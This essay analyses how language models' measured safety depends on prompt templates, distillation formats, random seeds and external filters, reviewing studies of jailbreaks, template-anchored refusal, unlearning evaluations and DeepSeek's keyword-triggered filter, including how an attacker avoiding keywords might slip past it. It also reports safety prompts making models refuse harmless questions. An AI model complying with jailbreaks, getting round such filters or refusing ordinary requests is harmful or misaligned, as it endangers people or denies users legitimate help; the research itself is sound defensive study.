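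Anyone who calculates such a share must therefore choose a mix of contexts. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, raises the same problem for genes. Researchers could count all environments equally, choose a mix that suits their question, or use the existing mix. For language models, the last option would make the share depend on usage, as the average over contexts in use does.

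Lewontin concluded that heritability estimates for human traits were useless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry describes a consensus among philosophers of biology that such estimates are misleading about genetic causes, but also lists several defenders, of whom Sesardic is the most forceful. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, accepts most of Lewontin's argument but thinks "useless" goes too far. An estimate for one population can be meaningful and useful if people recognise that it applies only to that population.

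Freese's position seems right for language models too. A host choosing between two models for one service can learn what it needs from the difference in their measured safety under that service's template. That figure becomes misleading when someone repeats it as the amount of safety that fine-tuning removed from the weights.

Lewontin allowed one exception. If the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, the effects of genotype and environment are additive, and the mix of environments doesn't matter. The exception would apply here if the loss of safety were the same in every template, but the losses in the first table range from 1.08 to 22.33 points.

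Part of that spread may come from counting in percentage points. When a rate is close to zero, the same shift in a model's tendencies moves it by fewer points. Odds, the number of harmful answers divided by the number of safe ones, are less affected by this. If the parent's rate under the safety prompt is 0.75 percent, fine-tuning in plain chat multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by roughly 2.5 to 5 in all five templates. On that scale the damage to the weights looks fairly even, and the safety prompt mostly keeps it out of sight. (The figure for the safety prompt is shaky, since 0.75 percent is three answers out of 400.)

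But switching to odds doesn't remove the interaction for the model trained with the safety prompt. Its odds of a harmful answer rose more than 20-fold under that prompt and less than threefold in plain chat. The two models also switch rank, which no change of scale can undo. The model trained in plain chat is safer than the other under the safety prompt but less safe in plain chat.

Lewontin thought geneticists should instead study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait each genotype produces in each environment. He admitted this was impossible for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same person in several environments. Testers who have a model's weights can run them in as many templates as their budget allows, as Lyu and colleagues did. If they publish the whole table, readers can look up the contexts that matter to them and don't need to divide the loss of safety between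 the weights and the template.

### Does distillation show the same pattern?

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, asked whether templates also matter in distillation. In their set-up, a small student model learns partly from human-written answers and partly by matching a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. Unlike distillation that uses only the text of a hosted model's answers, this method requires the teacher's probabilities.

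The experiment used three teacher-student pairs of open-weight models, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, and about 11,400 ordinary instructions with answers as training data. All the students had already been through safety training, so comparing a student before and after distillation shows how much of its own safety it kept, not how much it picked up from the teacher.

Budathoki and colleagues distilled each student model once in its family's chat format and once in plain text without the special markers. They then tested both versions in the chat format on four sets of harmful requests. The version distilled in the chat format had the higher attack success rate in all 12 comparisons. The gap was largest for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe instructions in 44 categories. Gemma's attack success rate was 16.0 percent before distillation, 19.2 percent after distillation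 in plain text and 51.4 percent after distillation in the chat format. The paper also reports results for ordinary fine-tuning, but some of those rows appear to mix fractions with percentages, so the distillation results are more reliable.

Budathoki and colleagues recommend distilling in plain text and deploying in chat if safety is the priority. This advice resembles "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing" and has the same limit. They also tested their models in plain text on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. The next table shows how much attack success changed, in points, compared with the same student before distillation, tested in the same format.

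| Student and test set | Tested in chat: distilled in chat | Tested in chat: distilled in plain text | Tested in plain text: distilled in chat | Tested in plain text: distilled in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SORRY-Bench | +4.14 | +0.64 | +19.24 | +15.46 |
| Gemma, SORRY-Bench | +35.32 | +3.14 | +51.59 | +21.07 |
| Qwen, SORRY-Bench | +4.70 | −1.36 | +9.17 | +12.73 |
| Llama, HarmBench | +27.57 | +17.63 | +7.12 | −2.13 |
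| Gemma, HarmBench | +8.00 | +2.69 | +9.81 | +17.06 |
| Qwen, HarmBench | +13.12 | +0.12 | +4.62 | +4.50 |

On SORRY-Bench, all three students trained in plain text seem to have kept their refusals almost intact when tested in chat, but they lost between 13 and 21 points when tested in plain text. The ranking of the two training formats also reverses in two of the six rows, Gemma on HarmBench and Qwen on SORRY-Bench, where the version distilled in plain text is less safe when tested in plain text.

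Budathoki and colleagues emphasise that the versions distilled in chat were less safe than the original students in both test formats. Their figures support this, so the damage from chat distillation isn't limited to the chat format. But the claim that plain-text distillation preserves safety better is reliable only for tests in chat.

### Is the student's template the main driver?

In the main experiment, the student and the teacher saw the same format. For Llama and Gemma, Budathoki and colleagues also tried giving the student and the teacher different formats. All the tests were in chat, and the figures are again changes in points from the student before distillation.

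| Student's format | Teacher's format | Llama, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Gemma, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Plain text | +0.64 | +17.63 | +3.14 | +2.69 |
| Plain text | Chat | −0.36 | −0.74 | +0.86 | +0.94 |
| Chat | Plain text | +1.61 | +1.26 | +2.29 | +1.19 |
| Chat | Chat | +4.14 | +27.57 | +35.32 | +8.00 |

They conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the loss. They base this on the two middle rows, where attack success is slightly higher in all four columns when only the student uses chat than when only the teacher does. But these differences are between 0.25 and 2 points, while the losses they are trying to explain are as large as 35 points.

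The table also shows the effect of each model's format more directly. When the teacher uses plain text, switching the student from plain text to chat raises attack success by 1 point in one column and lowers it in the other three. When the teacher uses chat, the same switch raises attack success in every column, by 4.5 to 34 points. The student's format therefore matters a great deal, but only when the teacher uses chat. The effect of the teacher's format likewise depends on the student's. Switching the teacher to chat lowers attack success in every column if the student uses plain text, and raises it by 2.5 to 33 points if the student uses chat.

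The largest losses occur only when both the teacher and the student use the chat template, which contradicts the claim that the student's template dominates. As with the bricks and mortar in Lewontin's example, the loss can't be divided between the two templates. Budathoki and colleagues come close to this reading when they write that matched chat distillation is the primary source of the loss.

There are two further reasons for caution. The mismatched students were compared only on safety, so they may have kept their refusals simply because they learned less. The 17.63-point loss for Llama in the first row also looks like an outlier, because with two other distillation methods, the Llama student trained in plain text scored about 12.5 percent on HarmBench, almost the same as before distillation.

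A similar worry applies to the main result. The students distilled in chat also became better at following instructions, so they may just have learned more of everything. One experiment counts against this, because increasing the share of chat examples in Gemma's training from half to all barely improved its instruction-following further but raised attack success on SORRY-Bench from 38.9 to 51.4 percent.

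### A change inside the model, measured in one format

Budathoki and colleagues also looked for the loss of safety in the models' activations. They averaged each model's activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as the model's refusal direction. Then they compared the direction before and after distillation using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical.

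The similarity was between 0.97 and 0.99 after distillation in plain text, but only 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama after distillation in chat. Harmful and harmless prompts also became harder to tell apart along the new direction. The direction seems to have some influence on refusals. In a small test with 40 harmful prompts, removing it from the chat-distilled Gemma raised attack success from 25 to 62.5 percent, and Qwen showed a similar rise. Llama's rate fell, partly because many of its answers stopped making sense.

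The similarity score depends on the input as well as the weights, because it is computed from activations, so it is not a context-free measure of safety in the weights. Budathoki and colleagues took all of these measurements in the chat format. Gemma's refusal direction was almost unchanged after distillation in plain text, with a similarity of 0.99, yet the same model lost 21 points on SORRY-Bench when they tested it in plain text. Someone would have to repeat the similarity measurement in plain text to learn whether the direction is also preserved there.

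### How large does a difference have to be?

Many of the differences in these tables are only a few points, and some are probably noise. Fraser and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, measured how much results vary when nothing important has changed. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on two sets of ordinary instructions, five times each with different seeds, and tested them on SORRY-Bench at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

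Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case, whatever the seed, but the size of the effect varied. In the most extreme case, the same Llama model with the same data and settings gave harmful answers to 73 percent of requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. Repeated tests of one fixed model also varied, generally more after fine-tuning than before. A higher temperature raised the average rate of harmful answers for Llama, though a researcher using only one seed could have reached a different conclusion. It had no clear effect on Mistral.

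A spread of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. Two fine-tuning methods would then have to differ by about 11 points for a single run of each to separate them with 95 percent confidence, or by about 5 points with five runs of each. A standard deviation of 4 points is close to a worst case, since in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues it ranged from about 0.1 to 4 points across three seeds.

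Seeds matter for claims about a method, such as "fine-tuning on maths problems weakens refusals". They matter much less for a claim about one particular derivative, because its weights already exist and nobody needs to know what another training run would have produced. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of requests and from random sampling of the answers. If two models each answer 400 requests once, and the tester wants to generalise to similar requests, the difference has to exceed roughly these margins:

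| Attack success rate of both models | Smallest difference that counts |
|---|---|
| About 1 percent | 1.4 points |
| About 10 percent | 4 points |
| About 30 percent | 6 points |

Testers can detect smaller differences by comparing the models request by request. Suppose the parent answers 80 of 400 requests harmfully and the derivative answers 100 harmfully. If the tester compares only the totals, the 5-point gap is within the margin of error. But if the derivative fails on 30 requests that the parent handled safely and refuses 10 that the parent answered harmfully, a split that uneven would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

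Such a comparison needs more than one answer per request. According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a test with a single answer misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts. The average flip rate, a measure of how often repeated answers to a prompt switch between refusal and compliance, was 7.8 percent at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1. The paper recommends at least three answers per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. Misclassifications matter more in a list of the refusals that a derivative has lost, where each one is a separate mistake, than in an overall rate, where some cancel out.

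By these standards, the 8-point loss in plain chat, the 17-point loss in the Alpaca text template, and the 16-point interaction between weights and context are real. The 1.08-point loss under the safety prompt is about four extra harmful answers in 400 and could be due to chance. The differences of up to 2 points between the mismatched students are too small to show which template matters more.

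## Why do refusals depend on the text around a request?

The weights process a request together with the text around it, so changing the template changes their input. That alone doesn't explain why Lyu and colleagues found chat templates generally safer than text ones. How a model processes a conversation helps explain the difference.

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. In each layer it computes activations for every token, and components called attention heads copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones. A system prompt comes before the request, so its activations can't contain information about the request. A chat template usually adds a few fixed tokens after the request, and their activations can contain that information. The model then picks the first word of its answer, which often shows whether it will refuse.

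### The tokens between request and answer

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that models with refusal training decide whether to refuse largely from information gathered at those few fixed tokens. They call this template-anchored safety alignment. Llama 3's template has five such tokens, including the word "assistant" and a line break.

The study covered six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Each harmful request had a harmless partner with the same number of tokens, so length couldn't explain any difference.

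They first looked at how each attention head, at the last token before the answer, divides its attention among all the tokens so far. In all six models, when the request was harmful rather than harmless, the largest shifts in attention were towards the template tokens and away from the request. For example, one head in Llama-3-8B focused on the word "tea" in a question about green tea, but on "assistant" when the request was for ways to get round plagiarism detection.

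Attention shows which tokens a head takes information from, but that information may not affect the answer. To test whether it does, Leong and colleagues used activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful request, but replaced the information that heads took from one group of tokens with the corresponding information from a harmless request. They then measured how far this moved the model towards complying. Grading full answers for every replacement would have taken too long, so they used a score computed from the activations at the last token. On average, this score distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 98.7 percent accuracy.

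Replacing the information at the template tokens changed the score substantially, even when done for only a few of the most influential heads, while replacing it at the request's own tokens had little effect. For most of the models, a large gap between the two effects remained no matter how many heads were included.

The effect also showed in complete answers. With harmless information at the template tokens, the models complied with harmful requests about as often as under three known jailbreaks, or more often. The contrast was greatest for the two Llama 3 models, which had resisted some of the jailbreaks well. (This kind of intervention needs access to a model's internals, so nobody can do it by typing a message.)

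Leong and colleagues looked inside the models in their usual chat formats. Their results show that by the time a model picks its first word, most of the information it uses to decide on a refusal has passed through the template tokens. The results don't show that the template's wording matters, because other tokens in the same position might collect the same information.

Still, the bottleneck could explain why wording matters. If refusal training always used the same few tokens, the model may have learned to gather signs of harm at those tokens, and may do so less reliably at a label such as "Answer". This would fit the higher attack success rates in text templates, but it is an inference from two separate experiments.

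Jailbreaks seem to work partly by disturbing the same process. Leong and colleagues checked each template token in each layer of Llama-3-8B for activations typical of harmful requests. When a jailbreak failed, this signal was weak in the early layers but rose sharply in the middle ones, to about the level of an ordinary harmful request. The signal rose only modestly when a jailbreak succeeded. So text in the user's message can weaken a refusal by changing what reaches the template tokens, even if the host keeps the template fixed.

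### Checking for harm during the answer

A model that mostly decides whether to refuse before writing its first word has little protection if that decision is wrong. Leong and colleagues therefore tried to detach the decision from the template. They applied a harm detector, fitted to the activations at the template tokens, to the answer as the model wrote it. Detectors from the middle layers stayed fairly accurate over the first 50 tokens. Whenever the detector fired, they added the harm signal back into the activations, which tends to make the model refuse.

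They tested this on two models against three jailbreaks. AIM is a hand-written prompt, AmpleGCG adds machine-generated character strings, and PAIR uses a second language model to keep rewriting the request.

| Model | Jailbreak | Attack success, normal (%) | Attack success, detached (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | AIM | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9b | AmpleGCG | 62.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9b | PAIR | 94.3 | 11.9 |
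| Llama-3-8B | AIM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | AmpleGCG | 29.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | PAIR | 56.6 | 16.2 |

The large drops show that these models can carry a usable harm signal well into an answer without acting on it. But the method leaves the weights unchanged. Leong and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and acknowledge that the learned shortcut remains and that other models may not have it. The detector and the correction belong to the serving software, like the activation classifiers that OpenAI runs on some hosted models.

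*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes another way to catch harm late in an answer, this time by using the template. Partway through an answer, the software inserts the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. As the answer gets longer, harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart at the inserted tokens but harder to tell apart at the most recent ordinary token. Inserting the tokens can stop a harmful answer at any point.

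This makes refusals depend less on how an answer begins, but it relies even more on a particular set of tokens. It also supports the idea of template-anchored refusal, since the harm signal is clearest at the kind of token Leong and colleagues studied.

Li, Jiang and Wei's *DeTAM* describes a third method, which adjusts attention directly. They compared a model's attention when it resisted a jailbreak with its attention when it didn't, and identified the heads that jailbreaks affect most. While the model runs, their software shifts attention back to what the user is really asking for, also without retraining.

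To make refusals in the weights less dependent on format, a developer would have to change the training. Leong and colleagues suggest training on examples of attacks or suppressing the features that make the shortcut possible, but they leave both for future work.

### What a safety prompt changes

A safety prompt comes before the request, so it can only affect how the model processes the tokens that follow. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) considered two ways this might work. The prompt might help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or the model might already tell them apart and the prompt might just make it more likely to refuse.

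They wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with the help of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each harmful question was paired with a harmless one that used the same verb, such as how to capture a person against their will and how to capture precious moments with a camera. They tested eight open-weight chat models of about 7 billion parameters on these questions, without a safety prompt and with each of three safety prompts: the official Llama 2 prompt, a shortened version of it, and the official Mistral prompt.

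For each question, they recorded the top layer's activations at the last token of the input. In a chat template, that token is usually one of the fixed tokens after the request. Each recording is a list of thousands of numbers, so they reduced it to the two dimensions that captured most of the variation and plotted it.

Without a safety prompt, the harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups. Adding a prompt moved both groups in similar directions, usually towards the region where the model refuses more often, and didn't noticeably widen the separation. The prompts therefore made models refuse more harmless questions too. On a separate set of 100 harmless questions, Llama-2-chat refused 1 without a safety prompt and 19 with the Llama 2 prompt.

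A two-dimensional plot could miss a subtler improvement in recognising harm, but Zheng and colleagues also have evidence from an intervention. They replaced the words of the prompt with numbers and tuned those numbers without changing the model's weights. One goal of the tuning was to push harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it, and another was to keep the two kinds of question distinguishable.

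With both goals, average compliance on MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful questions, fell from 9.8 to 1.6 percent. Without the goal of distinguishing the questions, it fell almost as far, to 1.8 percent, but without the refusal goal it fell only to 7.8 percent. For these models, the problem seems to have been a weak connection between the harm signal and the refusal.

The same safety prompt had very different effects on different weights. The next table gives the share of MaliciousInstruct questions that each model complied with when it had no safety prompt and when it had the Llama 2 prompt, the default in this experiment.

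| Model | No safety prompt (%) | Default safety prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 1 | 1 |
| CodeLlama-Instruct | 3 | 2 |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 51 | 10 |
| Orca 2 | 70 | 22 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 77 | 31 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.2 | 30 | 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 77 | 9 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 66 | 1 |

With Meta's default prompt, Llama-2-chat complied with 1 percent of harmful questions and Mistral-Instruct v0.1 with 31 percent, even though the prompt cut Mistral's rate by 46 points. Meta wrote the prompt for its own models, but it still worked better on Mistral-Instruct v0.1 than Mistral's official prompt did, with 20 percent compliance against 31 on the paired questions.

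With the default prompt, Llama-2-chat and the later OpenChat model look equally safe, at 1 percent each. Without it, Llama-2-chat stays at 1 percent and OpenChat rises to 66 percent. A tester who used only the default prompt would miss this difference. Llama-2-chat and CodeLlama-Instruct had been through extensive safety training, and most of the others had not.

The plots suggest that the prompt pushes every request some distance towards refusal, and that the result depends on where the weights had already placed the request. Llama-2-chat already refused nearly all the harmful questions, so the prompt mainly made it refuse more harmless ones. The prompt pushed harmful questions far enough for OpenChat to start refusing them, but often not far enough for Mistral-Instruct v0.1.

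This account would also help explain why a model can look safe with a safety prompt after fine-tuning but much less safe without one. Fine-tuning may change the weights in a way that moves requests away from refusal, but this has little visible effect as long as the prompt moves them back far enough. Zheng and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, however, so they didn't test this directly.

### Missing knowledge can depend on format too

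A developer might try to avoid the weaknesses of refusals by removing dangerous knowledge from the weights, since a model that doesn't know how to make a weapon can't explain it in any template. But a test in one format can give a false impression of what a model has forgotten, as Qi, Wei and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

Qi and colleagues examined Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), a method meant to make a model unlearn weapons-related knowledge and keep it from relearning it through fine-tuning. TAR's developers had applied the method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and released the resulting model. Qi and colleagues tested it on the biology part of WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. This part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing gives about 25 percent. A higher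 score means the model is less safe.

The standard test sends each question without a chat template and takes whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The TAR model scored 24.0 percent, so it appeared to have lost its knowledge of the subject. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's chat template and read the model's free-form answers, it scored above 45 percent. The results were similar whether GPT-4o or people read the answers.

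Two things changed between those scores, the text around the question and the way of reading the answer. Qi and colleagues also varied the text alone, while still scoring by the most likely letter. Besides the chat template, they tried adding a single token that marks the start of a text. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Text added to the question | Original Llama 3 | First TAR version | Later TAR version |
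|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Chat template | 56.5 | 30.0 | 25.1 |
| Start token | 73.2 | 39.8 | 24.3 |
| Chat template and start token | 50.2 | 35.4 | 25.1 |

For the first TAR version, adding both the template and the start token raises the score from 24.0 to 35.4 percent. Reading the free-form answers then adds at least another 10 points, roughly as much as the first change.

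The start token has a larger effect than the chat template. On its own, it raises the score by almost 16 points, far more than chance could explain with this many questions. Llama 3's usual chat format begins with a start token, so the standard test left out a token that is present in ordinary use.

In the column for the original Llama 3, the score falls from 73.2 to 50.2 percent when the chat template is added to the start token, even though nobody had removed any knowledge from this model. In the chat format, a model tends to reply in sentences that don't begin with an answer letter, so the most likely letter becomes a poor guide to its answer. Letter scoring in the chat template probably hid some of the first TAR version's remaining knowledge for the same reason.

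The later TAR version doesn't show the jump. It scored between 24 and 28 percent in all four formats, and its score also stayed low when Qi and colleagues read the free-form answers. TAR's developers said the data meant to preserve the first version's general abilities had contained a lot of biology, which they removed for the second version.

However, the later version often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?". Qi and colleagues measured this using perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts a text poorly. The later version's answers to basic biology questions had an average perplexity of 16.4, compared with 3.8 for the original Llama 3, and this rose to 91.6 with the start token added. A model that produces nonsense about biology will also score near 25 percent on a biology test. The later version also became much worse at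 unrelated tasks. Its score on grade-school maths problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent.

A stable score doesn't mean that the knowledge has gone, either. The later version regained much of its score on the hazardous questions after fine-tuning on data unrelated to what TAR was meant to make the model forget. Qi and colleagues argue that such data shouldn't restore knowledge that the weights no longer contain. They also found that the model resisted direct relearning less than it had seemed to. When they repeated three of the developers' fine-tuning attacks five times each with different random seeds, the best run of each attack reached more than 60 percent. The developers had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely.

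The first TAR version failed when the format changed, while the later one passed that test but still failed under fine-tuning. To claim that a model has lost some knowledge, a developer needs to run both kinds of test and check that the model can still answer harmless questions on the same subject.

### Can refusal be located in particular weights?

If refusals came from a small, identifiable set of weights, anyone making a derivative could keep those weights fixed and train the rest. Researchers have proposed several methods for finding such a "safety region". Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested whether four of these methods find the same region when the search uses different harmful requests.

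The methods work at different scales. One scores individual weights by how much they contribute to refusals, using either of two scoring rules. Another scores whole rows or columns of weights, called neurons, and a third looks for a run of consecutive layers. The last searches the small add-on matrices used in LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. Li and colleagues ran each method with ten sets of requests, producing one region per set. They measured overlap as the number of components in all ten regions divided by the number in at least one, so identical regions would score 1.

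Most of the overlaps were between 0.28 and 0.72, but the LoRA method on Mistral had an overlap of only 0.01. When Li and colleagues removed the components that also mattered for harmless instructions, the overlap dropped to between 0.14 and 0.37 for the methods based on individual weights and neurons. Many of the weights that help a model refuse seem to be ones it also needs to understand requests.

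They could not fully reproduce the layer method. Its first stage found a consistent range of middle layers where harmful and harmless requests begin to look different. The second stage, which is supposed to narrow that range to specific safety layers, gave different results for different sets of requests.

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable region. That seems right, but the overlaps are far above chance. In one case on Llama-2-7B-Chat, regions that each contained the top 1 percent of weights had an overlap of 0.29. Ten random selections of that size would have almost no weights in common. It might be more accurate to say that the regions share a core set of weights, while the rest vary with the data.

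The boundary of the region moves more when the requests differ more. Nine of the ten sets of requests came from one source, and the neuron method gave similar regions for all of them in Llama-3-8B. With general-purpose neurons removed, adding the ninth of these sets reduced the overlap by 3.3 percent, while adding the remaining set, from a different source, reduced it by 23.7 percent. Testing with several samples from one source could therefore make a region look more stable than it is.

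The study covers only weights and varied the requests but not the template, so it can't show whether a model uses the same weights to refuse in a chat template as in plain text. Running the same search in both formats and comparing the regions could test this. Li and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for their results, that the parts of a model involved in refusal are spread out and depend on the input. If so, the regions might also differ between formats.

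Li and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found freezing a model's safety region preserved refusals during fine-tuning, and one that found it didn't prevent fine-tuning attacks. They suggest that other neurons might take over the function of the frozen ones. A simpler problem is that frozen weights still receive activations from weights that fine-tuning has changed, so their output can change too.

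Even a perfect freeze would preserve the parent's refusals along with their dependence on format.

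## How much of a vendor's measured safety comes from filters outside the model?

A template or a safety prompt affects refusals by changing what the weights process. A filter can leave the model's answer unchanged but stop it from reaching the user, which makes the service safer without changing the weights. For a hosted service, usually only the vendor can run the same tests with the filters on and off.

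DeepSeek-AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, tested R1 with and without the filter used in its own service. When testers used jailbreak prompts, R1 gave unsafe answers to 86 percent of questions without the filter and 4 percent with it. The results appear in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), published in *Nature*.

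### How DeepSeek's filter works

DeepSeek calls its filter a risk control system. After each exchange, software checks the user's message against a fixed list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the message and the answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with a review prompt. The system uses V3's review to decide whether to retract the exchange.

The review prompt gives V3 the role of a content safety manager and lists eleven standards. They prohibit invented private information and advice on illegal activity, as well as profanity, predictions of a stock market crash within six months, and false promises such as an offer to ship a package. One standard requires answers to comply with local policies and laws. V3 must analyse the answer and then output the numbers of the standards the answer violates, or −1 if there are none.

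The keyword check covers only the user's message, so V3 never reviews a harmful answer if the message contains none of the keywords. DeepSeek publishes the full review prompt but only describes the keyword list, so a host who wants to copy the system has to write a new list.

V3's weights are open too, and DeepSeek also tested V3 as a chat model. Under jailbreak prompts, it gave unsafe answers to 36.4 percent of questions, but only 2.3 percent when the filter was on and V3 reviewed its own flagged answers. The same weights that produced the harmful answers usually flagged them when run with the review prompt, so DeepSeek's filter is itself a set of weights in a particular context. Zheng and colleagues similarly found with safety prompts that models can often distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without acting on the difference.

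### R1 with and without the filter

DeepSeek's in-house test has 1,120 questions, with 20 in Chinese and 20 in English on each of 28 sensitive topics. GPT-4o sorted the responses into three classes. "Unsafe" responses violate the safety standards, "safe" responses address the question and acknowledge the risks, and "rejected" covers both refusals by the model and blocks by a filter. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

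| System | Ordinary questions: unsafe (%) | Ordinary questions: rejected (%) | Jailbreaks: unsafe (%) | Jailbreaks: rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 without filter | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
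| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |

The filter removed about two-thirds of R1's unsafe answers to ordinary questions and 95 percent of those to jailbreaks. So the filter's share of the measured safety depends on the test. With the filter on, 91.5 percent of ordinary questions ended without an unsafe answer, and 74.8 percent would have done so anyway. For jailbreaks, the figures are 95.7 and 14.1 percent. The filter therefore accounts for a bit less than a fifth of the good outcomes in the first test and about 85 percent in the second. (This is what the filter adds to these particular weights. It might also have blocked many of the requests that R1 handled safely by itself.)

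With the filter on, R1 did better on jailbreaks than on ordinary questions. This may be because jailbreak prompts are long and more likely to contain a listed keyword, or because the resulting answers are more obviously harmful. DeepSeek doesn't say the jailbreak templates were designed to get past the filter, and an attacker who worked out which words to avoid might succeed more often than 4.3 percent of the time.

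The filter moves R1 from the highest unsafe rate of any system in both tests to a lower rate than all four models from other companies. Its lead over o1 and Claude on ordinary questions is small enough to be chance, but its lead on jailbreaks is not. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking is out of date.

DeepSeek writes in its own summary that R1 performs exceptionally well on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. This is true of DeepSeek's service, which includes the filter, but not of the weights that people download. With the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6 percent of these questions, and only V3 with the filter did better. Without the filter, the rate was 28.9 percent, the worst of all the systems tested.

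The filter also hides most of the safety difference between R1 and V3, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Their unsafe rates under jailbreaks differ by 49.5 points without the filter and by 2 points with it.

### Why the comparison with closed models is uneven

DeepSeek's figures for other companies' models measure the weights together with any filters the company runs. It is therefore fair to compare Claude or o1 with the filtered R1, but not with the unfiltered R1, which is only the weights. DeepSeek could not test o1's weights alone. It presumes that o1 rejects half of the ordinary questions because OpenAI applies strict filters, but strict refusal training could produce the same figure.

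The rejection rates still allow a rough estimate. If a vendor's filters can only block answers, any unsafe answer they hid appears in the table as a rejection. The unsafe rate of the weights alone therefore lies between the reported unsafe rate and the sum of the unsafe and rejected rates.

| System | Possible unsafe rate of the weights, ordinary questions (%) | Possible unsafe rate of the weights, jailbreaks (%) |
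|---|---|---|
| R1 (measured) | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 to 14.3 | 26.2 to 48.1 |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0 to 59.4 | 12.1 to 91.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 to 39.1 | 30.4 to 87.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 to 19.2 | 29.7 to 54.9 |

Claude's and Qwen's weights would still have done better than R1's in both tests even if every rejection by either model was a filter hiding an unsafe answer. But the ranges for o1 and GPT-4o include R1's figures, so the results can't show whether their weights are safer than R1's.

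These ranges are valid only if the vendor's other components do nothing except block. A vendor may also use a hidden safety prompt or add instructions to suspicious requests, as Anthropic sometimes does. Then some safe answers also depend on the context, and the true rate for the weights could be above the upper limit.

DeepSeek concludes that open models face more severe jailbreak problems than closed ones because copies run locally have no risk control system. Its figures support this strongly for R1 but less strongly for open models in general. Qwen2.5, also an open-weight model, gave unsafe answers to 29.7 percent of the jailbreak prompts, about the same as GPT-4o. DeepSeek doesn't say whether it ran Qwen locally or through a hosted service.

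### When a blocked answer counts as a success

A filter's apparent benefit also depends on how the test scores a refusal, and DeepSeek counted every block by a risk control system as a safe response. On HarmBench, where a higher score is safer, the filter raised R1's score from 35.0 to 89.3, moving it from below GPT-4o (72.7) to above o1 (84.0).

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and DeepSeek also scored it with that reasoning hidden. Without the filter, R1 scored 35.0 with the reasoning shown and 58.0 with it hidden, so a host can gain 23 points on this benchmark by not showing users the reasoning.

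DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to copyright requests, such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". This probably explains only part of the score, because copyright is one of four areas that HarmBench covers and R1 failed on 65 percent of the requests. The filter also removed most of the failures, even though none of the eleven review standards mentions copyright by name.

DeepSeek also reports an average over six safety benchmarks, which the filter raises from 85.9 to 95.0. Only HarmBench has separate scores with and without the filter, so the whole increase comes from that benchmark.

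In a further test, DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 languages and gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. The filter raised R1's score from 74.2 to 85.9 percent of the maximum, close to Claude's 88.3. Scores rose in every language, with gains ranging from 6 percentage points in Khmer to 18 in Bengali. But a service that refused every question would score 80 percent, more than GPT-4o's 75.2, so a filter can get most of the available points by blocking many questions.

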